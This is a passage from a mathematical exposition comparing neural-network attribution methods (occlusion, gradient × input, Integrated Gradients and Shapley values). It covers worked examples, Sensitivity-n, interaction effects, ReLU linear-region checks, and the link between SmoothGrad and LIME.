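where $t^*$ is some value between $b_i$ and $x_i$. Rearranging, and writing $\partial_i$ and $\partial_{ii}$ for the first and second derivatives in feature $i$, gives

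$$f(x) - f(x_{[i \to b]}) = d\,\partial_i f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}d^2\,\partial_{ii} f(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the point on the occlusion step at which feature $i$ has the value $t^*$. The first term on the right is gradient × input and the second is the gap.

Because $d$ is squared, the sign of the gap depends only on which way the curve bends. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 3$ with a zero baseline, the slope increases from the baseline to the input, so the slope at the input is larger than the average slope. Gradient × input gives 18, occlusion gives 9, and the gap is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 9 \cdot 2 = 9$. If the curve flattens towards the input, gradient × input gives the smaller value. The sigmoid function rises from 0.5 at 0 to 0.982 at 4, so occlusion gives about 0.48, but the slope at 4 is so small that gradient × input gives only 0.07.

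The gap is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$ times the largest value of $|\partial_{ii} f|$ on the step. If the curvature is roughly constant, halving the distance to the baseline cuts the gap to a quarter but the contribution only to about half. Replacing a black baseline with a lightly blurred copy of the image will therefore usually improve agreement between the two methods, even though the model is no more linear than before. This makes agreement figures from studies with different baselines hard to compare.

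### Linear in each feature separately

The gap formula contains no cross-derivative such as $\partial_{ij} f$, which measures how the slope in feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. This is because occlusion holds feature $j$ fixed, and gradient × input uses the slope at that same value of $j$. Comparing the two methods can therefore detect curvature within one feature but not interactions between features.

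For a differentiable score and a fixed baseline, occlusion and gradient × input agree on all features at every input exactly when the score is linear in each feature separately, meaning that every curve $g$ is a straight line. Such a score can still contain interactions, such as products of different features. This result is derived here and is not a published theorem.

One direction is immediate, since a straight line has the same slope everywhere. For the other, suppose the methods agree for every value $t$ of feature $i$:

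$$g(t) - g(b_i) = (t - b_i)\,g'(t)$$

Let $h(t) = \dfrac{g(t) - g(b_i)}{t - b_i}$, the average slope between the baseline and $t$. By the quotient rule,

$$h'(t) = \frac{(t - b_i)\,g'(t) - \big(g(t) - g(b_i)\big)}{(t - b_i)^2} = 0$$

so $h$ is constant above the baseline and constant below it. Both constants must equal $g'(b_i)$, because $g$ is differentiable at the baseline. Hence $g$ is a straight line.

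The last step fails if the score has a corner exactly at the baseline. For $f = |x|$ with a baseline of 0, both methods give $|x|$ at every input except 0 itself, although the function is not linear. ReLU networks can have such corners, so for them full agreement implies only that each $g$ is straight on either side of the baseline. (Corners elsewhere on the occlusion step are the usual cause of disagreement in these networks.)

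Functions that are linear in each feature separately are called multilinear. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, define them as sums of products in which no variable has a power above 1. With two features, the general form is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = c_0 + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + c_{12}x_1x_2$$

With ten features there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ coefficients, and a linear model uses 11 of them. The other 1,013 belong to interactions, and none of them makes occlusion and gradient × input disagree.

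### The product as a test case

The simplest such interaction is the product $f = x_1x_2$, where both methods gave each feature the whole score at (1, 1). The same happens at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, where the score is 6. Occlusion gives each feature 6, and so does gradient × input (2 × 3 and 3 × 2), so each method's attributions sum to 12.

Integrated Gradients moves both features together through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. Along that line, the slope in $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and the slope in $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1. The attributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the score.

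Sun and Sundararajan give a more realistic example. A firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys, times the price in foreign currency, times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. They multiply each slope at the final values by the change in that variable, which is gradient × input with the first quarter as the baseline. The other values in the table follow from the formulas.

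| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Occlusion | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

If the firm used the first two rows to set bonuses for its manufacturing and purchasing departments, the amounts it attributed to those departments and the currency market would add up to 44.5 more than the actual increase. The agreement between the two rows does not prevent this error.

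Integrated Gradients differs because cross-derivatives do enter its formula. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus to the slopes along its path gives

$$\text{IG}_i = d_i\,\partial_i f(x) - \sum_j d_i d_j \int_0^1 \alpha\,\partial_{ij} f\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $d_i = x_i - b_i$. For the product, $\partial_{12} f = 1$, and the correction for each feature is 2 × 3 × ½ = 3. Something similar appears in the work of Taimeskhanov and Garreau, whose bound on the remainder depends on the model's largest curvature in any direction, anywhere in the input space, multiplied by the number of features. Their result covers only complete methods, which rules out occlusion.

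The reverse situation also exists. A score such as $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has curvature but no interactions, and here occlusion agrees with Integrated Gradients but not with gradient × input. At (2, 3) with a zero baseline:

| Score | Gradient × input | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2 = 7$ | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| $x_1x_2 = 6$ | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 13$ | 8, 18 | 4, 9 | 4, 9 |

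### Removing several features at once

A test that can detect interactions has to remove features together. Ancona and colleagues used such a test after comparing two maps of a handwritten zero for a network built from sigmoid units. Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. A viewer might prefer the first map, since an empty middle is good evidence for a zero. They then deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. Deleting occlusion's top pixels changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They attributed this to the pixels in the middle, which each matter little alone but lower the score when many are deleted.

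This led them to define Sensitivity-$n$. An attribution $a$ satisfies it if, for every set $A$ of $n$ features, the attributions in the set add up to the change in score when all of those features go to their baselines together:

$$\sum_{i \in A} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{[A \to b]})$$

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When $n = N$, the only possible set contains all the features, so Sensitivity-$N$ is the same as completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies.

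For the product at (2, 3), Sensitivity-1 requires $a_1 = 6$ and $a_2 = 6$, while Sensitivity-2 requires $a_1 + a_2 = 6$. No pair of numbers satisfies both, so no attribution method can. Occlusion satisfies the first and Integrated Gradients the second. With $N$ features, $N$ attributions would have to satisfy $2^N - 1$ conditions, one for each nonempty set of features (1,023 for ten features).

### Proposition 4

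Ancona and colleagues generalize this in their Proposition 4, which covers five methods: gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, and two methods that pass the score backwards through the network one layer at a time, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. According to the proposition, all five satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on its task, and in that case they all give the same attributions.

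The "if" half follows from the proof at the start. On a linear model, setting the features in $A$ to their baselines lowers the score by the sum of $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ over $A$, which is the sum of their attributions. The same holds for ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. Ancona and colleagues show that both multiply the input by a modified gradient, which replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the ratio of its output to its input (or of their changes from the baseline). In a linear network, these ratios are all 1.

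For the "only if" half, they argue that any nonlinear model must have two features whose joint removal changes the score by something other than the sum of their separate effects. The nonlinear score $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is a counterexample. At (2, 3), removing the features separately lowers it by 4 and 9, and removing both lowers it by 13. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ on this model. The proposition is still true, because gradient × input, one of the five methods, gives 8 and 18 instead of 4 and 9.

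A repaired proof needs only two methods, occlusion and gradient × input, and only the conditions for $n = 1$ and $n = 2$. Assume that the score is differentiable and that both methods satisfy these two conditions at every input. Let $o_i(x)$ be the occlusion of feature $i$ at $x$.

1. Sensitivity-1 forces gradient × input to equal occlusion at every input. By the earlier derivation, the score is then linear in each feature separately.
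2. Now remove features $i$ and $j$ one after the other. The total change is $o_i(x) + o_j(x_{[i \to b]})$. Sensitivity-2 requires it to be $o_i(x) + o_j(x)$, so $o_j(x) = o_j(x_{[i \to b]})$. Removing feature $i$ leaves the contribution of feature $j$ unchanged.
3. Repeating this for all the other features shows that $o_j$ depends on $x_j$ alone. Since the score is linear in $x_j$, there is a fixed number $w_j$ with $o_j = w_j(x_j - b_j)$.
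4. Removing all the features one at a time gives $f(x) = f(b) + \sum_j w_j(x_j - b_j)$, which is a linear model.

Step 1 rules out curvature, and steps 2 and 3 rule out interactions. Agreement between occlusion and gradient × input rules out only curvature, so Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ is a stronger condition.

Even when the attributions are complete, agreement at a single input does not rule out interactions, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. For example, $f = x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$ has a score of 0 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. Occlusion and gradient × input both give attributions of 0, 1 and −1, which are complete because they sum to the score. The interactions show up only when features are removed in pairs. Removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together leaves the score at 0, although their attributions add up to 1.

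The condition must also hold at every input to show that a model is linear. The cubic $t^3 - 2t^2$ satisfies it at $t = 1$, where occlusion, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all give −1. Even passing at a thousand inputs does not prove that a model is linear, although such coincidences become less plausible as more inputs and feature sets are tested. In practice no trained network passes exactly, so researchers measure how closely the sums of attributions track the changes in score.

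### How occlusion counts an interaction

It is possible to say exactly where the extra 6 in the product example comes from. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the score as a Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms by the features they contain. Terms with a single feature make up that feature's independent effect, $\psi_i$. Terms that contain exactly the features in a set $T$ make up the interaction effect of that set, $J(T)$. Together they account for the whole score:

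$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi_i + \sum_{|T| > 1} J(T)$$

Every term that contains feature $i$ has a factor $(x_i - b_i)$ raised to some power. Setting $x_i$ to $b_i$ makes all of those terms zero and leaves the others alone, so occlusion equals

$$f(x) - f(x_{[i \to b]}) = \psi_i + \sum_{T \ni i} J(T)$$

where the sum runs over interactions that include feature $i$. Each feature gets the full value of each interaction it takes part in. An interaction among three features is therefore counted three times.

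Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises a study room:

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the score is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9. The Shapley value divides the interaction equally and gives 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔. Gradient × input matches occlusion, giving 5, 2 and 2, as it must on a multilinear function.

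Powers above 1 separate the methods. For the term $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$ with a zero baseline, each method gives each feature the following multiple of the term's value:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | ⅖ | ⅕ | ⅖ | 1 |
| Shapley value | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |

The last two rows are from Deng and colleagues, and the occlusion row follows from their theorem. The first row comes from differentiating the term, which brings the exponent down as a multiplier. As the multilinear result implies when applied to this one term, occlusion and gradient × input agree on $x_2$, whose exponent is 1, and disagree on the other two features.

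For gradient × input, Deng and colleagues expand the score around the input instead of the baseline, and the method keeps only the first-order terms of that expansion. They therefore conclude that it allocates effects completely but approximates the model badly, whereas occlusion approximates the model well but allocates effects repeatedly. Yet the two methods return identical numbers on the product. The verdicts differ because of the choice of expansion point, so they are a poor reason to prefer either method on a multilinear model. The repeated allocation is also not an error if one reads each attribution as the effect of removing that feature alone. Deng and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy all their principles without being ideal.

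They also checked their formulas on a small sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits. First- and second-order terms alone reproduced occlusion's attributions with an average error of 2.46% and those of Integrated Gradients with 0.82%. However, the baselines were copies of the input with random noise added, so the test doesn't show how many terms a more conventional baseline, such as a black image, would need.

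A Taylor series does not work for ReLU networks, because of their corners. Fortunately, Deng and colleagues prove that $J(T)$ equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that one can compute from occluded inputs without any derivatives. For a model with two features it is

$$J(\{1,2\}) = f(x_1, x_2) - f(b_1, x_2) - f(x_1, b_2) + f(b_1, b_2)$$

For the ReLU model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Neither feature has an effect on its own, so the entire score comes from their interaction, which is why occlusion gave 1 to both features.

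In a larger model, applying the same four-run formula to features $i$ and $j$, with the others at their actual values, gives the sum of all interactions that contain both. This equals the sum of their two occlusions minus the effect of removing them together. Single-feature occlusion already provides three of the four runs, so each pair needs one more. Checking every pair in a 100-word passage takes 4,950 extra runs.

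## Checking whether a network is linear over the occlusion step

Occlusion and gradient attributions can disagree even when the network is linear near the input, because the baseline usually lies outside the input's linear region. Users choose a baseline such as a black pixel or a mask token to represent absence, which doesn't ensure that it lies in the same region as the actual value. Anyone with access to the network's hidden units can check, for each feature, whether the whole occlusion step stays in the region. Occlusion already requires most of the runs needed for this check.

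Consider a network with one ReLU,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

at the input (2, 1) with a zero baseline. The sum inside the ReLU is the unit's pre-activation. At the input it is 3, so the unit is on, the score is 3 and the slopes are 2 and 1. At the baseline it is −2, so the score is 0.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Single-feature occlusion | 3 | 1 | 4 |
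| Integrated Gradients | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

As $x_1$ falls from 2 to 0 with $x_2$ held at 1, the unit switches off at $x_1 = 0.5$. Up to that point the score falls from 3 to 0 with a slope of 2, and it stays at 0 for the rest of the step. The average slope over the step is therefore 1.5, and occlusion gives 2 × 1.5 = 3. Occluding $x_2$ lowers the pre-activation only from 3 to 2, so the unit stays on and the two methods agree on $x_2$.

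Integrated Gradients moves both features together through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, where the pre-activation is $5\alpha - 2$. The unit is on when $\alpha > 0.4$, which is 60% of the line, so both attributions are 60% of gradient × input. The attribution for $x_2$ is therefore 0.6, although its own occlusion step stays in the region.

### Comparing the on/off patterns

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a test that can prove a network is linear along a step. It uses the activation pattern, which records whether each unit is on or off. With the pattern fixed, every pre-activation is linear in the input, so requiring a unit to be on (or off) restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that meet all these conditions form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. So if the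 pattern is the same at both ends of an occlusion step, the network is linear along the whole step.

For each feature, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the actual input and record the sign of every pre-activation.
2. Record the signs for the occluded input too. Occlusion needs this run anyway.
3. If all the signs match, occlusion and gradient × input must agree on this feature, for every logit.
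4. If any sign differs, find where the pattern first changes by bisection. Test the midpoint of the step, continue in the half nearer the baseline if the midpoint still has the original pattern, and continue in the other half if it does not.

Bisection works because the points with the original pattern form an unbroken stretch that starts at the input. Lee and colleagues stop when they have located the change to within $10^{-7}$. Max pooling also requires recording which value is largest. A pooling unit with $n$ inputs adds $n - 1$ boundaries, so Lee and colleagues recommend average pooling, which adds none.

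The comparison must include every hidden layer. Take

$$S = \text{ReLU}\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(x - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - x)\big)$$

at $x = 4$ with a baseline of 0. The outer unit is off at both ends of the step, which might suggest a flat line, but the score rises to 1 at $x = 2$ and falls again. The two inner units reveal this, since each has a different state at the two ends. Occlusion and gradient × input both give 0 here, so they agree on a function that is far from linear over the step. The pattern check is most useful in cases like this one, because it separates agreement that follows from linearity from agreement that may be a coincidence.

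A mismatch in the patterns is weaker evidence than a match, since a unit can turn on or off without changing the slope of the output. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, distinguish such a switch from a kink, where the slope does change. A switch produces no kink if every route from the unit to the output passes through a unit that is off. They prove that this almost never happens in wide networks with random Gaussian weights, because it requires an entire later layer to be off, which has probability $2^{-100}$ for a layer of 100 units. The proof does not extend to trained weights, so on a trained network differing patterns show only that the slope may have changed.

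If every feature passes the check, occlusion and gradient × input give the same attributions, but Integrated Gradients can still differ. For $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the pre-activation is 1.5 at the input and 0.5 after either feature is set to zero, so both features pass. Occlusion and gradient × input both give each feature an attribution of 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.75, because the pre-activation is −0.5 at the all-baseline input and the ReLU is inactive for the first quarter of the path. One more run, on the all-baseline input, extends the check to Integrated Gradients. If the activation pattern there also matches the pattern at the original input, the whole line from the baseline to the input lies in the same linear region.

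### Finding the nearest boundary

Pattern comparison gives a yes or no for one step. A distance shows how much room there is. Since each pre-activation $z_j$ is linear inside the region, Lee and colleagues can compute the shortest move, in any direction, that reaches a boundary:

$$\min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_j(x) \rVert}$$

The minimum is over all hidden units, and the denominator is the length of the unit's gradient with respect to the input. In the opening example, the minimum is $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.34$.

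An occlusion step has a fixed direction, so the calculation is even simpler. As feature $i$ moves towards its baseline, each pre-activation changes at a constant rate. Those that move towards zero reach it after a distance of

$$t_j = \frac{|z_j(x)|}{|\partial_i z_j(x)|}$$

The smallest $t_j$ is the distance the feature can move before the pattern changes. In the example, this distance is 3/2 = 1.5 for $x_1$, whose occlusion step has length 2, and 3/1 = 3 for $x_2$, whose step has length 1.

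Both formulas need the slope of every hidden unit, and ordinary backpropagation would find these one unit at a time. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the on/off pattern, which makes the network linear. They run this frozen network on an all-zero input and, for each feature $i$, on an input with a single 1 in position $i$. The slope of a pre-activation in feature $i$ is the difference between its values on these two inputs. With $N$ features this takes $N + 1$ runs, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. In their training code, a step took 0.027 seconds with this method and 0.31 seconds with backpropagation.

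*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also uses distances to ReLU boundaries, but to judge how deep a hidden representation lies inside its linear region. For each layer, it measures the distance from the values that enter the layer to the layer's own boundaries. These distances are in the hidden layer's units, so they cannot be compared with the length of an occlusion step. A comparable distance requires the gradient in the denominator to be taken with respect to the network's input.

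### Shrinking the step

Many networks have no on/off pattern to compare, because they use smooth units. A third check needs only the score. Move the feature part of the way towards its baseline, by a distance $t$, and divide the change in score by $t$:

$$r(t) = \frac{f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i - t)}{t}$$

For a feature below its baseline, $t$ is negative. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the ratio approaches the slope at the input, and at the full step it is the average slope. If the score is linear over the step, the ratio is the same for every $t$. For $x_1$ in the example:

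| Step $t$ | Score after the step | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 3 | 1.71 |
| 2 (full occlusion) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The ratio is exactly 2 up to the boundary and then declines. In a network of smooth units, it would normally start to change immediately, by about half the curvature times $t$. Plotting the ratio against the step length shows whether a disagreement comes from a corner far from the input or from curvature close to it. Matching activation patterns prove that the network is linear over the step, but a constant ratio at ten step lengths does not, because the score could leave the line and return to it between two of them.

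Rounding error distorts the ratio when the step is very small. Most networks compute in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. For $t = 10^{-6}$ in the example, the computed ratio is about 1.907 instead of 2. The 32-bit numbers just below 2 are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so the computer stores $2 - 10^{-6}$ as the nearest of them, and the feature moves by only $9.54 \times 10^{-7}$. For $t = 10^{-8}$, the stored value is 2 itself and the ratio is 0. Dividing by the difference between the stored values corrects the first ratio, but it does not remove the errors from rounding in each layer of a deep network.

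It is safer to start from the full step, halve it repeatedly, and stop once the ratio settles near the slope from backpropagation. If the ratio becomes erratic before it settles, one should repeat the test in 64-bit arithmetic before concluding that the network is nonlinear.

### How large the regions are

Lee and colleagues measured linear regions in a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. It has four hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each and takes pixel values from 0 to 1. No two of the 10,000 test digits shared a linear region. For each digit, they found the smallest change to a single pixel that alters the activation pattern, and the median was 0.0053. One grey level in an 8-bit image is 0.0039, while occluding a white pixel with black changes it by 1, about 190 times the median.

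The figure is a worst case, because it describes whichever of the 784 pixels reaches a boundary soonest. The move may also be one that no occlusion would make, such as turning a black pixel darker than black. And leaving the region may mean only that one unit out of 1,200 has switched, which might barely affect the slope. So these measurements show that we cannot assume linearity over steps as long as an occlusion, but not how many pixels fail the check or how far the two methods differ on them.

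Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions. The distance to a unit's boundary is its pre-activation divided by the length of its gradient, so their method, called ROLL, penalises long gradients and pre-activations close to zero. It adds this penalty for each unit to the usual training loss:

$$\lVert \nabla z_j \rVert^2 + C \max(0,\, 1 - |z_j|)$$

where $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. The next table shows the results on the digits, with distances on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

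| Training | Accuracy | Median distance, any direction | Median distance, one pixel | Largest distance, one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 0.087 |
| ROLL | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.053 | 0.63 |
| ROLL, larger $C$ | 97% | 0.030 | 0.16 | 2.2 |

By the single-pixel measure, regions became about ten times larger with no loss of accuracy, and 30 times larger with a loss of one percentage point. In the last row, the largest distance is more than the full range of a pixel. This means that for at least one test digit, every single-pixel occlusion stays in the region, so occlusion and gradient × input must agree on all 784 pixels for any baseline between black and white. For the median digit, the distance is only 0.16. In this network, some visually similar digits, such as a 1 and a 7, fell in the same region.

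ROLL had less effect on a larger network. For an 18-layer image classifier with about 270,000 inputs, computing the distances took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the slopes changed when every pixel could move by up to 8/256. In a worst-case search on 1,024 images, the median change was only 6% smaller with ROLL than without it. In the standard network, the perturbed images visibly changed the slope maps but changed the predicted label for only 42 of the 1,024, so a stable prediction is not evidence of stable slopes.

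Linear regions are denser in some parts of the input space than in others. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that the maximum number of regions typically grows exponentially with the number of layers and input dimensions, but also cites findings that trained networks have relatively simple regions near their data. According to Özkan and Hirsch, earlier work by Humayun and colleagues found that late in training, regions move away from the data and gather around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

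Özkan and Hirsch count how many times units switch along a straight line, which is close to what the pattern check needs. For a random network with one input, they derive the expected count from the variances of the weights and biases. With variances of 2 and 1 in every layer (in their scaling), about $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{2/\ell}$ of the units in layer $\ell$ switch as the input goes from −1 to 1. This is 61% of the first layer and 50% of the second, so a network with two layers of 100 units has about 110 switches.

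They then trained networks on breast-cancer data and counted switches along lines between pairs of held-out patients. Training reduced the count between patients of the same class and increased it between patients of different classes. An occlusion step does not usually end at a real patient, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests that the choice of baseline affects how many switches occur along a step. The usual advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero may favour inputs on the other side of the decision boundary. The path used by Integrated Gradients in particular would then cross the part of the input space where switches are densest.

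### Other claims of local linearity

A paper may report local linearity over too small a region to link occlusion with gradients. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) look for the hidden units that matter most to a network's response. They want to measure a unit's importance by how much the output changes when its activation is set to zero, which is occlusion applied to a hidden unit. Running the network once per unit would take too long, so one of their methods uses the slope times the activation instead. They also prove that the pathways they select are locally linear in a ball around the input. Setting a unit to zero may be a much larger change than that ball covers, so the proof does not justify replacing occlusion with the slope times the activation.

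Their experiments show that removing units can change the activation pattern. They applied several pruning methods, which remove units while trying to preserve the response, to an ImageNet classifier and kept 10% of the units. A greedy method that they designed to fail kept a set in which about 69% of the units had been off in the original network and came on only after the removals. Among the published pruning variants they tested, the lowest figure was still about 8%. These experiments removed most of the units at once, so removing a single unit should have a much smaller effect.

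A different claim concerns language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrites the computation of a language model at a given input as an exactly equivalent linear system. Most current language models have no piecewise linear regions, because they use smooth gates, normalisation layers and attention, which weights information from different words by a softmax. Golden handles these by freezing part of each operation at its value for the given input:

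- In a normalisation layer, which divides by a measure of the spread of the values, the divisor becomes a constant.
- In an activation such as Swish, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, the sigmoid factor becomes a constant.
- In attention, the weights become constants, and only the values they multiply still vary.

What remains is linear in the input. Multiplying the input embeddings by its matrix of slopes, the detached Jacobian, reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. Golden shows this on six model families, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

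The match holds only at the input where Golden froze the terms. For example, a single Swish unit at $x = 2$ has a sigmoid factor of 0.881, so its frozen version is $0.881x$, and both equal 1.762 at that point. At $x = 1$ the real unit gives 0.731, but the frozen version gives 0.881. The ordinary slope at $x = 2$ is 1.091, because it includes the effect of $x$ on the gate, and extrapolating with it gives 0.671 at $x = 1$. The frozen version, though exact at $x = 2$, therefore predicts the change less accurately than the ordinary slope. Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian would be very different a short distance away, but considers this less of a concern for language models, whose inputs are always whole tokens. It is a serious concern for occlusion, because replacing a word with a mask token is a large change to the input that also changes the gates and attention weights.

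An exact rewriting isn't unique either. At (2, 3), the product $x_1x_2$ equals $3x_1$ with $x_2$ frozen and $2x_2$ with $x_1$ frozen. Both reproduce the score of 6, but the first attributes all of it to $x_1$ and the second all of it to $x_2$. Occlusion attributes 6 to each. Language models contain many such products. SwiGLU, the activation in Llama 3, multiplies a Swish term by a second linear function of the input. Golden freezes the Swish term, but freezing the second function and the sigmoid would be just as exact. Also, if a word matters because it determines which other words get attention, freezing the attention weights removes that effect from its attribution. The low reconstruction error cannot show which terms to freeze.

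ReLU networks without bias terms need no freezing. Their output equals the ordinary slopes times the input, an observation Golden credits to Mohan and colleagues. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales every pre-activation by the same factor, so the pattern doesn't change. The line from a zero baseline to the input therefore stays in one region, and gradient × input must equal Integrated Gradients. Occlusion moves the input along one axis instead of towards the origin, so it can still cross a boundary. This explains why the two gradient methods agreed with each other but not with occlusion in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which is a ReLU network without biases.

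### Averaging over a neighbourhood

If the linear regions are tiny, the slope at one point may poorly summarise the model's behaviour even close to the input. A common remedy is to average the slope over a neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of neighbourhood as separate from the choice of baseline, which is useful here because averaging changes only the neighbourhood.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) connects two explanation methods, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME called C-LIME. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies. LIME also creates altered copies of the input, but it uses only the model's outputs, fitting a simple model, usually linear, to them and reporting the simple model's weights. C-LIME fits a linear function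 by ordinary least squares.

They prove that both methods converge to the same attribution as the number of noisy copies grows. If $a$ is a noisy copy of the input $x$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the common limit is

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{Cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)$$

For C-LIME this is the standard formula for the weights of a linear regression. For SmoothGrad it follows from Stein's lemma, which comes down to integration by parts. With one feature and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the Gaussian density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(a) = -\frac{a - x}{\sigma^2}\varphi(a)$, so

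$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \int f'(a)\,\varphi(a)\,da = \int f(a)\,\frac{a - x}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi(a)\,da = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

The theorem has several conditions:

- The features are continuous, which excludes words and categories.
- Both methods draw from the same Gaussian, centred on the input, with an invertible covariance matrix.
- The regression gives every copy equal weight and has no penalty on large weights. The original LIME weights copies by their closeness to the input and can limit the number of features it uses.
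- The model has slopes almost everywhere, with a finite average size.

The last condition must also require that the model has no jumps. A decision tree has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns zero, but C-LIME gives a positive weight if the tree's output rises near the input. ReLU networks have no jumps, so the theorem applies to them.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small networks of smooth units, using simulated data, the finances of Polish companies and online shopping sessions. The average difference between SmoothGrad's and C-LIME's attributions shrank as the number of copies grew, and was already small at 100 copies. The theoretical guarantees require far more copies. The number required for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number for C-LIME grows slightly faster than linearly. C-LIME would therefore need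 a lot of computation on images, but it works without access to the model's gradients.

They also prove that wider noise makes both attributions more stable. If the input moves by a small distance, neither attribution can change by more than that distance times the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$. But wider noise also averages over more of the input space, including places where the model behaves differently than it does at the input.

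None of this makes either method equivalent to occlusion. The noise moves all features at once and is centred on the input, whereas occlusion moves one feature a fixed distance to a baseline that may be far away. The opening example shows the difference. With independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature, the expected slopes are 2 and 1 times the probability that the unit is on, which is 91% for $\sigma = 1$. Multiplying them by the distances from the baseline, 2 and 1, gives contributions to compare with occlusion:

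| Attribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, no noise | 4 | 1 |
| Smoothed, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed, $\sigma = 1$ | 3.64 | 0.91 |
| Smoothed, $\sigma = 2$ | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Single-feature occlusion | 3 | 1 |

Smoothing scales both slopes by the same probability, so the contributions always have a ratio of 4 to 1. Occlusion gives a ratio of 3 to 1, which no noise level can reproduce. With $\sigma = 2$, smoothing happens to match occlusion on $x_1$ but disagrees with it on $x_2$, where the unsmoothed slope was correct.

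## Testing both methods against a known answer

A researcher can test occlusion and gradient × input on a model whose correct attribution is known before either method is run. This is a stricter test than comparing the methods with each other, which doesn't show which one is right when they disagree, or that either has answered the user's question when they agree.

### Building the test

The test has four steps:

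1. Write a function whose attributions follow from its formula, and fix the baseline.
2. Generate data from the function and train a network on them.
3. Confirm that the network has learned the function.
4. Run each method on the network and compare its attributions with the known ones.

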